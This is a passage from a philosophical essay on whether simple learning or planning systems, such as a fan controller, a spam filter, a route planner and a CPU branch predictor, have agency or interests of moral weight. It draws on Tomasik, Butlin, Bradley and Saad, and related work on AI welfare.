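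Tomasik thinks that a goal-directed system may matter even if it never learned. He imagines an elderly woman whose brain can no longer learn from reward. Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine, impairs this kind of learning in real patients. The woman would still act on what she had learned before and could tell her friends about her experiences, and Tomasik would still care about her a great deal. Because she still enjoys some things and dislikes others, her case shows that a being can have interests after it stops learning from reward. A fan controller that has stopped learning may never have liked or disliked anything, so her case doesn't show that it has interests.

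### Reward as a training signal

The reward may be only a training signal, a number that changes a program without being anything the program wants. Calling that number a "reward" is not evidence that the program wants it, just as naming a number "distress" is not evidence of distress. After training, a frozen controller can keep working when no part of the machine calculates a reward. Some training methods do not reward individual systems at all. As Reducing Suffering explains, an evolutionary method tries many randomly varied controllers and discards those that perform badly, so no single controller has to undergo any consequences.

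This objection is weaker against systems that use estimates of reward when they choose what to do. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes an algorithm called R-Max, which records where each action leads and how much reward to expect there. It then calculates several steps ahead and chooses the first action of the sequence with the highest estimated reward. The estimates are therefore part of how it chooses, rather than only something that shaped it earlier. Butlin argues that learners that look ahead like this can do something that people may reasonably call acting for reasons.

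### Agency without feeling

Neither learning nor looking ahead shows that a system feels anything. People learn many skills, such as buttoning a shirt, partly without being aware of it. On DeGrazia's view, the fan learner has no more interests than the fixed rule unless some of its states are pleasant or unpleasant. It is a better candidate for having interests on the view that desires can be enough for welfare without consciousness, but a table of two numbers is much simpler than the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss.

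Some philosophers think agency might give a thing moral status even without feeling. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, says it is not obvious that a being must be sentient to have moral claims. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) examines whether AI systems might soon have "robust agency", with reinforcement learning as one case study. It links acting on intentions to planning, memory and learning, and treats these abilities as evidence of robust agency, though it allows that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It considers research on planning at several levels of abstraction and on forming alliances in the board game Diplomacy, both far beyond a program that learns to control a computer's fan.

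In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests in its own right. They focus on detailed computer emulations of human brains and advanced successors of current AI models, and argue that making such systems safe could easily involve mistreating them. One safety technique they discuss is changing a system's goals.

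An engineer who reverses the fan learner's reward also changes a goal, though only in a very weak sense. By Bradley and Saad's standard, she would need to consider the learner only if there were a non-negligible chance that it had interests. This standard alone does not separate learners from ordinary computers, because someone who gave some credence to Tomasik's view of laptops might think that even the fixed rule had a small chance of mattering. The evidence does separate them, because the learner, unlike the fixed rule, has at least a simple form of one ability that may be relevant to agency.

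### A spam filter, a planner and a branch predictor

A spam filter can learn without pursuing a goal. Each time the user marks a message as spam or not spam, the filter adjusts how much weight it gives to certain words. Butlin mentions spam filters among the systems that do not seem to be agents. Like AlexNet, such a filter learns the correct answer for each item but does not learn to influence which items arrive next. Suppose someone changed the mail program so that it sent messages the filter classified as spam to the inbox and the rest to the junk folder. If the user kept labelling messages correctly, the filter would keep giving the same answers, even though the inbox was now full of spam. An ordinary computer runs no learned filter, but the case shows that adding one would not be enough to give it a goal.

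A program can plan without learning. One that finds the shortest route across a map compares possible sequences of moves and chooses the best, but it may learn nothing from the journey. Butlin denies that planning is enough for agency, because a planner that relies on a map from its programmer has little autonomy. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, which a route planner seems to have in a limited form. The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a less definite result. If a road closes, the planner chooses another route if somebody corrects the map, but otherwise it carries on unchanged, like the fixed fan rule.

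Anyone who wants agency to exclude ordinary computers faces a serious difficulty, because these computers run so many planners. Characters in video games find their way around walls, a conventional chess program looks several moves ahead, and a database compares ways of finding a record before it starts searching. Tomasik accepts that his concern for goal-directed systems extends to programs that optimise database searches. He says one can see the same kind of process in a protein that folds to minimise its energy. He gives such things exceedingly small weight.

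Requiring learning would exclude planners, but Butlin does not fully defend that part of Dretske's account. Discounting a planner's goals because somebody else chose the destination would also exclude the fan learner, since somebody else chose its reward.

The *branch predictor* is a harder case still, because it is a part of the ordinary computer that does adjust to results. At a branch, a program either jumps to another instruction or continues with the next one, and the processor guesses which will happen so that it does not have to wait. A simple predictor keeps a counter from 0 to 3 for each branch and predicts a jump when the counter is at 2 or 3. Within those limits, the counter goes up by one when the program jumps and down by one when it does not. In a loop that repeats a hundred times, the counter soon reaches 3. When the loop ends, the counter falls only to 2, so the predictor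 still guesses correctly when the loop starts again.

A predictor that also keeps a record of recent branches seems to satisfy Dretske's original conditions. Certain records tend to precede a jump, and the predictor learns to predict "jump" after them partly because of that correlation. Dretske's conditions would therefore imply that nearly every modern laptop contains a tiny agent. Butlin's amendment avoids this implication. The prediction affects how quickly the program runs but not which way the branch goes, and the processor gets the correct answer whatever the prediction was, so the predictor learns from correct answers, as a spam filter does.

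Rewiring the processor gives the same result. If correct guesses slowed programs down and wrong guesses sped them up, the predictor would still learn to guess correctly, and the laptop would get slower as its guesses improved. The predictor is therefore not an agent pursuing speed by the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Its engineers wanted speed, so they would have designed it differently for such a processor.

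Tomasik's broadest comparison still applies to the branch predictor. He points out that a *perceptron*, a simple program that learns to classify things, also changes its settings to reduce its errors, and that one could describe each error as a punishment. Some processors use perceptrons to predict branches. But calling an error a punishment does not make a wrong guess bad for the predictor. Neither branch is better than the other, and the counter estimates what the program will do next, not how well the predictor will do. Even if someone counted each correct guess as a reward of 1, the predictor would still lack the two estimates of future reward that Daswani and Leike's formula requires.
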